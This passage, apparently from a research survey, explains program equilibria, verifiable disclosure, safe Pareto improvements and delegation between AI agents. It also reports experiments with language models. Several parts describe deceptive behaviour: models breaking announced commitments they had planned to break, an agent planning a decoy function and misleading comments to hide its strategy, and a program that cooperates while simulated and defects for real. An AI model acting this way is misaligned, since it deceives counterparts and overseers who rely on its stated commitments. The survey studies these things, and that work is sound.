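An equilibrium of the device game can leave a country worse off than in the original game. If q is 0.25, country 1 averages 0.65 in the original game, where it makes the low offer and sometimes has to fight. Under the agreement, it offers 0.3 to a weak country 2 and 0.7 to a strong one, and averages only 0.6. It signs because country 2's device otherwise threatens war, which is worth 0.5 on average to country 1 when it doesn't know its opponent's strength. If the agreement instead offered 0.2 to a weak country 2 and 0.7 to a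 strong one, country 1 would average 0.675, and neither type of country 2 would do worse than in the original game. Both agreements are equilibria under the theorem, which doesn't select between them.

### Why players no longer need an incentive to tell the truth

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, had already extended commitment devices to Bayesian games, but without any way to verify a player's type. Her equilibrium payoffs have to meet an additional condition, incentive compatibility. It requires that no player would do better if the others acted as though it had a different type:

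xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ E[ uⱼ(t, μ(sⱼ, t₋ⱼ)) ] for every pair of types tⱼ and sⱼ,

where μ(sⱼ, t₋ⱼ) is what the players would do under the target if player j's type were sⱼ. The agreement between the two countries fails this test, because a weak country gets 0.3 by telling the truth and would get 0.7 by passing as strong.

The condition can make it impossible to guarantee peace. Ignoring the weak point, suppose country 2 can state its strength but not prove it. An agreement that always avoids war must then give both types of country 2 the same share, or one of them would lie. A strong country 2 would rather fight than accept less than 0.6, so country 1 gets at most 0.4. But country 1 averages 0.6 − 0.4q from war, which is more than 0.4 when q is below one half. For those values of q, no agreement that meets Forges's conditions can guarantee peace.

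With DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, the weak country would still like to pass as strong but cannot. Disclosure in their model is verifiable, so a device can reveal either the true type or nothing, and revealing nothing triggers the punishment. The incentive compatibility condition is therefore no longer needed.

Their 2022 version applies the same idea to an all-pay auction, where two firms bid for a good and the loser also pays its bid. Each firm's valuation s is private and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation and each bids s²/2. The two bids then add up to a third on average, which is half the winner's average valuation. Conditional disclosure would let the firms compare valuations and let the firm with the higher one win with a token bid. The disclosures need to be verified because both firms would otherwise claim a high valuation.

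Making disclosure conditional also matters. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, the contracts of Peters and Szentes can disclose types too, but only unconditionally. A player who deviates then learns the types of those trying to punish it and can exploit this information, so these contracts sustain fewer outcomes. It is also important that each player commits before seeing the other's information. *Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games* studies agreements that both players must still approve after the informed one has sent its signal, and finds that such agreements may not exist without further assumptions.

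### A program that discloses

These devices are as brittle as the exact-copy program, since they recognise only one set of devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that bases its decision on its counterpart's behaviour. It builds on Oesterheld's simulation program, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what its counterpart does in a simulation. Here, cooperating means disclosing one's type and playing one's part of the target.

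The program can return either an action or a disclosure decision. Each time one program simulates another, the simulation goes one level deeper. A shared random signal supplies one number between 0 and 1 for each level, and a program can read the numbers for its own level (`draw`) and the next level down (`next_draw`). The logic for two players is as follows.

```
def action(counterpart, draw, next_draw):
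    if next_draw < ε:
        if counterpart discloses without simulating anyone:
            play target
        else:
            punish
    else if counterpart does not disclose:
        punish
    else if draw < ε:
        play target
    else if counterpart plays its part of the target:
        play target
    else:
        punish

def disclosure(counterpart, draw, next_draw):
    if draw < ε:
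        disclose
    else if counterpart discloses and
            (plays its part of the target, or punishes, or next_draw < ε):
        disclose
    else:
        do not disclose
```

The program discloses to a counterpart that punishes. This rule matters when there are three or more players, because the players punishing a deviator need to know each other's types.

The simulations end when two neighbouring levels both have numbers below ε. At that point every disclosure program discloses and every action program plays the target. The programs one level up receive these outputs and do the same, and so on up to the real interaction. If everyone uses the program, everyone plays the target with certainty. The numbers have to be shared, or the simulations could multiply faster than they end, like the "hydra" in the previous section.

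A program cannot determine from the signal how deep in the simulations it is. If it could detect that it was at the top level, it could cooperate in every simulation, where the others are checking its behaviour, and then defect in the real interaction.

A deviator can exploit the program only when it cooperates without a full check, which requires a number below ε at one of the first two levels. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − ε)². DiGiovanni and Clifton show that nobody can gain more than

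δ = u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by switching to another program, where u is the highest payoff in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, u is 5. With ε = 0.01, (1 − ε)² is 0.9801 and δ is 5 × (1/0.9801 − 1), or about 0.10. The result is therefore an approximate equilibrium, whereas the abstract devices give an exact one.

A smaller ε makes the program safer but slower. At ε = 0.1, the simulations go roughly 100 levels deep on average, and the bound is 1.17, which is of little use. At ε = 0.01, they go roughly 10,000 levels deep on average. The number of simulations would be enormous unless the programs stored and reused their results, as those in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* do.

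When `next_draw` is below ε, the program cuts off and then punishes any counterpart that tries to run a simulation before disclosing. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that this will occasionally punish a program that would have cooperated.

### What the result takes for granted

The most demanding assumption is probably that types are verifiable. Inspectors can count tanks, but it is much less clear what would prove how highly a neural network values an item. The 2022 version of the paper points out that if an agent can prove its type only by sharing its source code, or all the parameters of a network without cleanly separated modules, it may expose other information that a counterpart can exploit. Conditional disclosure can handle this instance of the weak point problem in theory, but only if the devices bind what the counterpart does with everything it learns.

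The devices also have to be the ones actually running. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that program commitments run into difficulty when others can't inspect all of the code, or when someone can modify it afterward. The damage may be lasting when the information is private, because an agent cannot take back a secret it has disclosed.

Conditional disclosure also requires agents to show each other their commitments in a form that both can process. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and may lead to incompatible implementations. DiGiovanni and Clifton also warn of incompatibility. To protect private information, they suggest that copies of the agents might read each other's code inside a sealed environment.

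The common prior means that the players agree on the odds before anyone discloses anything. Suppose inspectors confirm that country 2's army is strong, but country 1 thinks such an army wins only half the time. Country 1 then expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war and turns down a share of 0.3. Even after the inspection, the countries can still disagree about how likely the army is to win. Two networks trained on different data could easily disagree in this way.

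Some requirements of the shared random signal are more plausible than others. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that players could all use the same natural source of randomness. Cooper and colleagues suggest instead that each player include a random string of bits in its program and that the programs combine these strings, much like the two random numbers in the previous section's shared lottery. But a finite string can support only a finite number of simulation levels, and a program that could detect it was at the last level could infer that it wasn't in a simulation and defect safely. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this too difficult to exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton's signal must also track how deep each simulation is without revealing that depth to the programs. Cooper and colleagues' programs, which use shortened lists of random numbers, don't need a signal that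 does this.

Cooper and colleagues also point out that DiGiovanni and Clifton let programs read each other's mixed strategies directly, including the probabilities. Without that access, a program has to estimate the probabilities from sampled actions, which is the problem discussed in the previous section.

Finally, the players have to agree on the target. When country 2 is strong, any share for it between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good as war for both sides. But if country 1's device aims for 0.65 and country 2's for 0.75, neither device classifies the other as cooperative, and the countries go to war. Simulation removes the need for matching code, but the targets still have to match. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents will need either to coordinate on a target beforehand or to be flexible about which targets they accept.

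A learned component would make the target harder to specify. DiGiovanni and Clifton would replace the three hard-coded lines that play the target with learned strategies. Hutter has done this for simpler programs of the same family, but how to do it for DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs remains an open question. The written rules would still compare the counterpart's action with the one the target prescribes, but if a network chooses the action, there may be no single correct one. The check would then have to accept a range of actions, such as any price from 40 to 60.

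## What changes when a delegate makes the strategic decision?

So far, each player has written a program that chooses its action. A player can also leave the choice to a delegate and specify only what the delegate should aim for. Economists call this strategic delegation and studied it in companies long before anyone applied it to software. They found that a player can gain by appointing a delegate whose aims differ from its own, if others can see the difference.

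### Delegates with different aims

Leskelä traces the formal theory to Vickers, who in 1985 added a stage in which each principal appoints an agent to play the main game. Fershtman and Judd applied the idea to managers in 1987. Leskelä's example is a manager whose only job is to keep the company in its market, regardless of profits. A rival considering entry can expect such a manager to fight harder than the owner would.

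A standard model with two firms shows what a firm can gain and lose by delegating. The firms sell the same product, and each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1. If they sell q₁ and q₂ units, each unit earns 30 − q₁ − q₂ after costs. If firm 2 produces q₂, a manager who maximises firm 1's profit produces q₁ = (30 − q₂)/2. When both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 10 units and earns 10 per unit, for a profit of 100.

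Now suppose firm 1's owner publicly promises its manager a bonus of b for each unit sold, and lowers the manager's salary to compensate. The manager then produces (30 + b − q₂)/2 units. Firm 2 sees the contract, expects more output from firm 1 and cuts its own. With a bonus of 6, firm 1 produces 14 units and firm 2 produces 8. Each unit earns 8, so firm 1 makes 112 and firm 2 makes 64. If only firm 1 delegates, its best bonus is 7.5, which raises its profit to 112.5 and lowers firm 2's to 56.25.

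But firm 2's owner can do the same.

| | Firm 2 pays no bonus | Firm 2 pays a bonus of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 pays no bonus | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| Firm 1 pays a bonus of 6 | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which paying the bonus is each owner's dominant choice, and a bonus of 6 is also the best reply to a rival's bonus of 6. Each firm therefore produces 12 units and earns 72, which is 28 less than if neither owner could commit. Only the customers gain, because the price falls by 4.

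Conditional contracts can solve this problem too. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in 1991 that publicly observable contracts with delegates can support cooperation between principals. In this example, each owner could sign a contract that pays no bonus if the rival's contract is identical and a bonus of 6 otherwise. An owner who signs anything else earns at most 72 instead of 100. None of this works if the rival can't see the contract, because firm 2 would then have no reason to cut its output.

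### Improving the outcome without predicting it

The owners in this model can calculate exactly how their managers will respond to a bonus. The owner of a neural network usually can't do this, and may be delegating because the network can analyze the game better than the owner can. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) asks what principals can still achieve if they can't even put probabilities on what their delegates will do.

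In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, the Demand Game, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and each can either raise an army or send only its leader. The payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first.

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | Leader, demand | Leader, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
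| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Leader, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Leader, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army invades one without, so raising an army strictly dominates not raising one. That leaves the four cells in the top left, where the delegates go to war if both demand the desert.

The countries can avoid the war by jointly changing their delegates' instructions. They tell the delegates not to raise an army, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as though it were as bad as war, with a payoff of −3 each. The delegates then face the same four payoffs as before:

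| | Leader, demand | Leader, refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Leader, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The delegates should now make the same choices without armies that they would have made with them. If they would have split the desert peacefully, they still do so on the same terms. If they would have gone to war, the leaders clash instead, and each country's actual payoff is 1 rather than −3.

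Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off, and this one is safe because it holds with certainty, however the delegates play. If Π(Γ) is the outcome when the delegates play game Γ, a changed game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every principal, with certainty.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the delegates never choose a strictly dominated action and that they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured.

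The principals can tell that they gain without knowing any probabilities, but an example shows how much they might gain. In the Demand Game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert with probability 1/4. War then occurs one time in 16, and each country averages 0.75. Under the new instructions, each averages 1.

The improvement depends on the instruction to treat the clash as a war. If the delegates knew that a clash actually gives each country a payoff of 1, demanding would strictly dominate refraining, and both would always demand. A country that would otherwise have got the desert and a payoff of 2 would then get only 1.

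Oesterheld and Conitzer also show how to put the agreement into a program game. They add one unusual instruction to the programming language, which tells an intelligent delegate to play a particular game. The principal need not understand how the delegate does this. Each country submits the following program:

```
if the other country's program is identical to this program:
    action = delegate(peaceful_game)     # the delegate decides
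    return action
else:
    return "army, demand"
```

They prove that for every safe Pareto improvement, some program equilibrium plays it, as long as the default outcome gives every player at least its minimax value. This is very close to the commitment program introduced at the start, except that the opaque component makes the strategic decision itself.

The program can enforce only half of the instructions. It could reject any action that involves an army, just as the trading program clips prices to a range, but no such check can establish that the delegate really treats a clash between leaders as a disaster. Suppose Bobbesia's delegate follows this instruction and still demands with probability 1/4, while Aliceland's delegate secretly acts on the fact that a clash is harmless and always demands. Aliceland then averages 1.75 and Bobbesia averages 0.25, less than the 0.75 Bobbesia would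 have had with armies and no agreement.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note that credibly showing that a delegate follows altered payoffs seems to require a lot of insight into how it makes decisions. They therefore look for improvements that depend only on promises about visible behaviour, which an observer can check after the game.

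The simplest promise rules out certain actions. In one example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract. Alice is a lawyer and by default hides loopholes in the text, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which leaves both of them less flexibility. If Alice credibly promises to leave out the loopholes, Bob no longer needs a simple contract. Alice and Bob can each make a low, medium or high demand, and the promise raises both payoffs by exactly 1 in all nine combinations. The bargaining problem is otherwise unchanged, so neither has a reason to bargain differently.

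Sauerberg and Oesterheld's other main tool is the token game. The players first promise what they will really do for each combination of token actions, then choose among those actions, which have no effect in themselves and can be as simple as writing on slips of paper. Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply this to two countries that dispute a newly ice-free seaway. By default, each country claims only the disputed part, either by announcement or with its navy. Claims to the full seaway offer larger combined payoffs, but dominance rules them out unless the countries can commit. The token game uses these larger payoffs in lotteries.

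| Choices on the slips | Default payoffs | Token game payoffs | What the countries really do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% chance of both announcing (2, 2), 40% each of two full-claim outcomes (8, −1 and −1, 8) |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Two-thirds chance of 8, −1, one-third chance of −1, 8 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Even chance of both announcing (2, 2) or a naval war (−10, −10) |

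Every token payoff is 2 plus 0.6 times the default payoff, so the two games are isomorphic and each outcome is at least as good as the one it replaces. The token game keeps a 50% chance of war because if two navies led to a pleasant result, sending the navy would no longer be a risk, and the countries might play quite differently. Since the stakes are real, the countries don't have to pretend to care about anything. An observer only needs to check that they draw the lottery and act on the result.

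A second paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), allows players to destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or make deals with outsiders. A deal with an outsider works in a game of chicken where both drivers get −9 if they crash and 3 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Each driver writes down "dare" or "swerve", but they then always play a safe outcome, for a combined payoff of 6. If both wrote "dare", they must together pay 24 to an outside investor, which leaves each with −9, as in a crash. They sell the right to this payment in advance and split the proceeds. If each writes "dare" with probability 1/6, as in the mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds. Selling it at that price raises the drivers' combined average payoff from 5⅓ to 6.

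The investor must have no influence on the game, and the drivers must not learn the price until afterwards, because the price might reveal how the investor expects them to play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments between players produced improvements substantially more often than earlier methods, and the improvements were larger. But the players also tended to face a harder choice among the possible improvements, because payments let each player ask for more of the gain.

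*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the reasoning to an outsider who decides which game other people will play. The outsider can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another without predicting how the players will play either one.

### Incompatible demands

All of these agreements require the players to change their instructions before making any commitment that rules out the change. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk worries that players may commit too early. Subagents bound to auditable instructions would help advanced AIs cooperate, but would also let them make demands they can't take back.

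Suppose two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has. Their demands would then total 120%, and neither successor could back down.

Being able to make conditional commitments may not solve the problem, according to the agenda. An AI could commit to demanding 60% unless it discovers an incompatible demand, in which case it would back down. But if others know this, they have a reason to demand more, so each AI may prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

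The agenda proposes safe Pareto improvements in response, because they reduce the harm from a failed negotiation without changing what each side demands. For example, even without agreeing on a fair division, the AIs could agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Suppose a criminal threatens to burn down a warehouse unless the AI that manages it pays. The owner could design the AI to care about a worthless shed as well, and to be just as likely to pay to protect it. If the shed is slightly easier to burn, the criminal should threaten that instead. The AI pays no more often than before, but when it refuses, only the shed burns. The criminal must believe that the AI really cares about the shed, so this example also depends on insight into the delegate.

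### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) expresses the idea as a program. In its example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. If the assistants choose the same slot, the principals get the payoffs below. Otherwise, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
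|---|---|---|---|
| First principal | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second principal | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Even programs that can read each other may fail to arrange this meeting, because the principals submit them at the same time. Each may expect the other's program to give way to a firm demand, and so submit "always slot 1" or "always slot 2". A renegotiation program keeps this demand as its default but adds a fallback:

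```
def renegotiate(counterpart):
    if counterpart is also a renegotiation program:
        outcome = result of my default program against theirs
        if my proposed improvement on outcome == theirs:
            play my part of the improvement
        else:
            play my part of outcome
    else:
        play my default program against counterpart
```

If both programs propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, the principals get 1 each instead of 0. Each program must first compute what both defaults would do. If the other side's default calls a network, this again requires access to that network.

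By definition, nobody loses if both principals add the fallback to fixed defaults. It is harder to show that each principal would choose to add it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume players are certain that renegotiation won't be punished, meaning that a counterpart who doesn't accept the proposed improvement will treat the new program exactly as it would have treated the old default. Under this assumption, adding some form of renegotiation never lowers a player's expected payoff.

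They also prove a result for a more flexible program that accepts a set of possible improvements. Under a similar assumption about beliefs, players always weakly prefer programs that guarantee them at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each player is guaranteed a payoff of 1, which slot 3 provides. Offering this much is relatively safe because a stubborn counterpart gets no more than it would have got by conceding. Players may still get no more than this minimum.

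### Objections to safe Pareto improvements

The meeting example also shows a weakness of the fallback. Without it, a principal who insists on its own slot gets 0 if the other insists too, whereas giving in would earn 1. With the fallback, insisting earns 1 even then, so a principal loses nothing by insisting. If both respond by always insisting, each always gets 1, even though they might otherwise have sometimes reached slot 1 or 2. The improvement is safe for any given defaults, but the principals may choose different defaults because they know about it.

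The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It considers two conditions that counterparts might impose before joining an agreement:

- Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part.
- Foreknowledge independence requires the same demand that the agent would have made had it known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

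An agent meets the first condition but not the second if it always demands 60% but would have demanded only 50% had it expected no fallback. Renegotiation programs meet the first by construction, because they run the same default in either case. It is an open question whether agents also need to meet the second, and it is hard to see how a counterpart could check what an agent would have demanded under different expectations.

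Even the first condition requires the players to verify counterfactuals. A counterpart needs to know how the program would have responded to a different program, as well as what it does in the actual interaction. If the default is "always slot 1", the counterpart can read this from the program's text. A learned default could react to small differences in its input, including signs that the other side is willing to renegotiate. The agenda suggests that surrogate goals might remove the need for this check, since a counterpart could instead verify that the agent's goal had changed. But verifying a change of goal in a neural network may be no easier than verifying how it would have responded to a different program.

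The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation is also open to dispute. The agenda argues that an agent can restrict the fallback to counterparts who don't bargain harder against agents that offer it, so bargaining harder would forfeit the fallback. But a counterpart might ignore such details and demand more from any agent that uses safe Pareto improvements. The more flexible program of DiGiovanni and colleagues also makes its offer too freely, which invites exploitation, although according to the agenda a simple condition would probably fix this. Their results also assume that players commit independently. An agent that commits first and announces it could change what others find worthwhile, and the Center's unpublished work on this case is still incomplete.

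Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and this recreates the original bargaining problem on a smaller scale. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can instruct its delegate to accept whatever improvement the other side proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In many cases this still leaves both better off than the default. The instruction doesn't help if both sides make firm and conflicting proposals.

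Finally, early decisions might rule out these agreements altogether. In one of the agenda's examples, a developer forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, as a safety measure. If a conflict left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests a narrow exception for that case, but it would need careful wording because it would let an AI change its own goals without supervision.

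### When the delegate is as opaque as its principal

Leskelä's objection applies to nearly every scheme that works by changing a delegate's aims. The new aims must already be credible, and a delegate that differs from its principal only in its aims may be just as hard to interpret. A rival firm can roughly predict how a manager will respond to a bonus because people have long experience of managers and bonuses, but it has no such experience of a neural network told to treat a harmless clash as a war. If an opaque AI appoints another opaque AI, the first AI's counterpart must still interpret a network, and must also trust that nobody has secretly rewritten the instructions.

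One solution is to make the delegate much simpler. *To Boldly Code*, a short story about programs that negotiate for their designers, compares its simple delegates to thermostats and network routers because they apply their decision rules without reflecting on how to improve them. This can make them legible, but they also accept losses that a more flexible negotiator might have avoided.

Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single bargaining situation and letting observers see the details of the training. They might then trust the delegate because they know what its training rewarded, even if they can't interpret the resulting network. Delegation can therefore make an agent more credible if the delegate is simpler than its principal or its training is open to inspection. However, Leskelä doubts that one can fully separate a bargaining situation from what happens afterwards. A more general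 agent would presumably have to carry out the agreement, and the counterpart would again have to predict that agent's behaviour.

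## What happens when learned systems write, read or fill in commitment programs?

The agents in the previous sections mostly exist in proofs and worked examples. Researchers have run experiments with learned systems, but most test one part of the design at a time. In some, a learned system fills in the missing parts of a scheme that people wrote. In others, a language model writes the whole program, or reads the counterpart's program and decides how to respond.

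### Learning inside a fixed scheme

An early experiment gave learners a loose version of Oesterheld's simulation program, which usually copies the counterpart's simulated move and occasionally cooperates without looking. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, let each agent learn four probabilities:

- how often it simulates its counterpart (at most 99.9% of the time)
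- how often it cooperates when it doesn't simulate
- how often it cooperates after a simulation in which the counterpart cooperates
- how often it cooperates after a simulation in which the counterpart defects

Oesterheld's program is one setting of these numbers, so the learners could in principle find it. The agents repeatedly played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and adjusted their numbers after each game. Each agent received 30 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 40 and the other received 0.

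Plain learners, which raise their own payoff assuming the other agent won't change, always ended up defecting, even when Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's program. In that case, cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. An agent that copies defections also copies accidental ones, and its counterpart then retaliates. Each learner therefore does slightly better by simulating less and cooperating unconditionally instead. But once an agent stops simulating its counterpart, the counterpart no longer has a reason to cooperate.

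Hutter then used learners that take each other's learning into account. Agent A chooses its numbers θ_A to raise

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η · ∂V_B/∂θ_B),

where V_A and V_B are the agents' average payoffs and η is the size of the step that A expects B to take next. B's step depends on θ_A, so A gains by choosing numbers that make cooperation pay for B. When η was about three times the real step size, mutual cooperation was almost certain. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner later cited the study only for its failure to reach cooperation, but that failure was specific to the plain learners.

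The same methods did much worse in chicken. A learner that assumed its counterpart would take larger steps could often make it swerve, and in one pairing it averaged 33 to the counterpart's 9.8. With a common approximation of the method and a large η, both learners could end up driving straight. Each agent is also just four numbers, not a neural network.

A second early approach had real networks act under a binding contract. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a payment rule, which took effect only if all the others accepted it. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract makes any defector pay the other player 1.5. The arrows show how this changes the payoffs.

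| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 → −1.5, −1.5 |
| Row defects | 0, −3 → −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If the other player cooperates, Row now gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. If the other player defects, Row gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant choice, and both players prefer signing the contract to getting −2 without one.

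Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium without empty threats maximises the agents' total reward. However, the agent who proposes the contract keeps the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused it. The result can fail if more than one agent may propose a contract.

One of Christoffersen and colleagues' test games, Cleanup, has apples that grow only if somebody removes waste from a river, which earns no reward in itself. The contract pays for each piece of waste removed, and the networks only have to settle the rate. Ordinary training worked poorly with four or eight agents, apparently because the networks had to propose and accept contracts before they had learned what those contracts were worth. The researchers instead trained the networks first under random contracts, then kept their play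 fixed and trained only the proposing and accepting. In nearly all the complex games, total reward then matched or exceeded that of a single controller trained to run every agent.

This tests a readable rule around a network, but the rule governs payments and leaves the network free to take any action. Nobody can break the contract, because the software builds the payment into the reward that the network learns from. The researchers designed each type of contract by hand, which they named as the main obstacle to using the method more widely.

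### Language models with binding agreements

Language models can negotiate their own terms without a ready-made menu of contracts, but they don't necessarily keep their word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models write a private plan, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of six different games. When models broke their announcements in the games with the most deception, they had already planned to do so in more than 90% of cases. The same model could be always honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding, which created payoff differences from the first round that lasted to the end.

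*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares unenforced promises with contracts that software carries out. Two copies of the same model each try to cross a small board of red, blue and neutral squares. One has red chips to pay for its moves, the other has blue, and each has two green chips for the neutral squares. They can promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they can break those promises. Across six models, players broke 32% of these unenforced promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

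In one kind of contract, a separate model turns the negotiation into a structured list of squares and who pays for them. Once both players accept the list, the software makes the payments automatically. In the other kind, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and a judge model rereads the conversation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covers the proposed move.

On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with the coded contract and only 46% with the natural-language one. The two kinds of contract covered about as many squares, usually too few to finish, but players with a natural-language contract proposed fewer than half as many extra trades as players with a coded one. In 94% of the cases where they turned down a trade, they said their contract made it unnecessary, compared with 74% under the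 coded contract. The vague agreement seems to have made them overconfident about what it covered.

Both versions put a fixed rule around part of what a network does. In the natural-language version, the software calls a learned component during the game, as a commitment program would. But that component is a neutral judge, so neither player has to trust the other player's network. Wyse and colleagues also ran most models only once per board, always playing each model against a copy of itself, and several of the models were already old in 2026.

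The closest test of a readable delegate that acts for a network comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. Six language models played four games in which individual and collective interests conflict, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one condition, each player proposed a "mediator", a public rule that acts for anyone who delegates to it. The players voted on the proposals and then decided whether to delegate to the winner or play for themselves. A suitable mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma is:

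```
if both players delegated:
    cooperate for both
else:
    defect for the player who delegated
```

With this rule, an agent never does worse by delegating than by playing for itself. If the counterpart also delegates, both get the payoff for mutual cooperation. If it doesn't, the mediator defects for the agent, which is the best reply.

In another condition, the models could sign contracts for payments between players, much like those of Christoffersen and colleagues. In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

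| | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Payment contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models were fairly good at designing mediators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of their proposals, and voters need only one good proposal to choose from. However, GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, sometimes chose at random to be unpredictable, even after recognising that delegating was its best option.

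A network that delegates here lets a short public rule make its decision. But the rule never calls the network, and because the experimenters' software ran the rule, no player had to check that it was the one in force. Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work games in which agents read each other's source code.

### Models as authors

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did study such games, using the language model Kimi K2 to write the programs. In each of ten rounds, two agents saw each other's previous code and wrote new Python programs, which then played a ten-move repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could also read each other's current code as they ran. A second set of agents played the Coin Game, where a player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The finished programs did not call a model, so the experiment tests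 networks that write code but not programs that contain a network.

Each agent was instructed to maximise its score, to maximise it cooperatively, or to maximise it and deceive the other player where useful. All three types generally earned most against cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, even though they attempted exploitation most often and were the only type to use feints (programs designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency.

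A second model, GPT-4o, identified the feints with access to each author's private plan as well as the code. A counterpart would have only the code, so these counts of attempts to mislead don't show how often a counterpart could have noticed them.

An agent playing the Coin Game planned one such feint. It had worked out that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule, which let it predict the opponent's reply to each possible move. It planned to hide this calculation behind harmless-sounding function names, add a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move`, and describe the method in a comment as a slightly improved greedy heuristic. The finished program was less deceptive. It had neither the decoy nor the comment, and anyone who reads its main loop can see that it calculates the opponent's reply.

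Programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round and much less later, when they relied more on the opponent's past moves. Later strategies were still mostly written in response to the opponent's, since GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of them as independent. But relying on past moves is closer to ordinary repeated play than to the program equilibria of the earlier sections.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated which instruction would spread if successful agents became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting mix. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mix determined the outcome. The cooperative agents may have survived there because tit for tat is easy to write. One model wrote all the programs, so other models might produce a different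 pattern.

In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, not only exact copies. Two independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves on average, and in 305 of 306 cases after a round of mutual cooperation. This is much less brittle than comparing texts. However, the instructions suggested crude tests, such as counting the word "DEFECT" or treating very short code as simple and perhaps friendly, and a hostile author could easily write a program that passes them. The programs could also fall back on tit for tat, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code.

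### Models as readers

Reading strategic code used to be very difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored the code and played at random.

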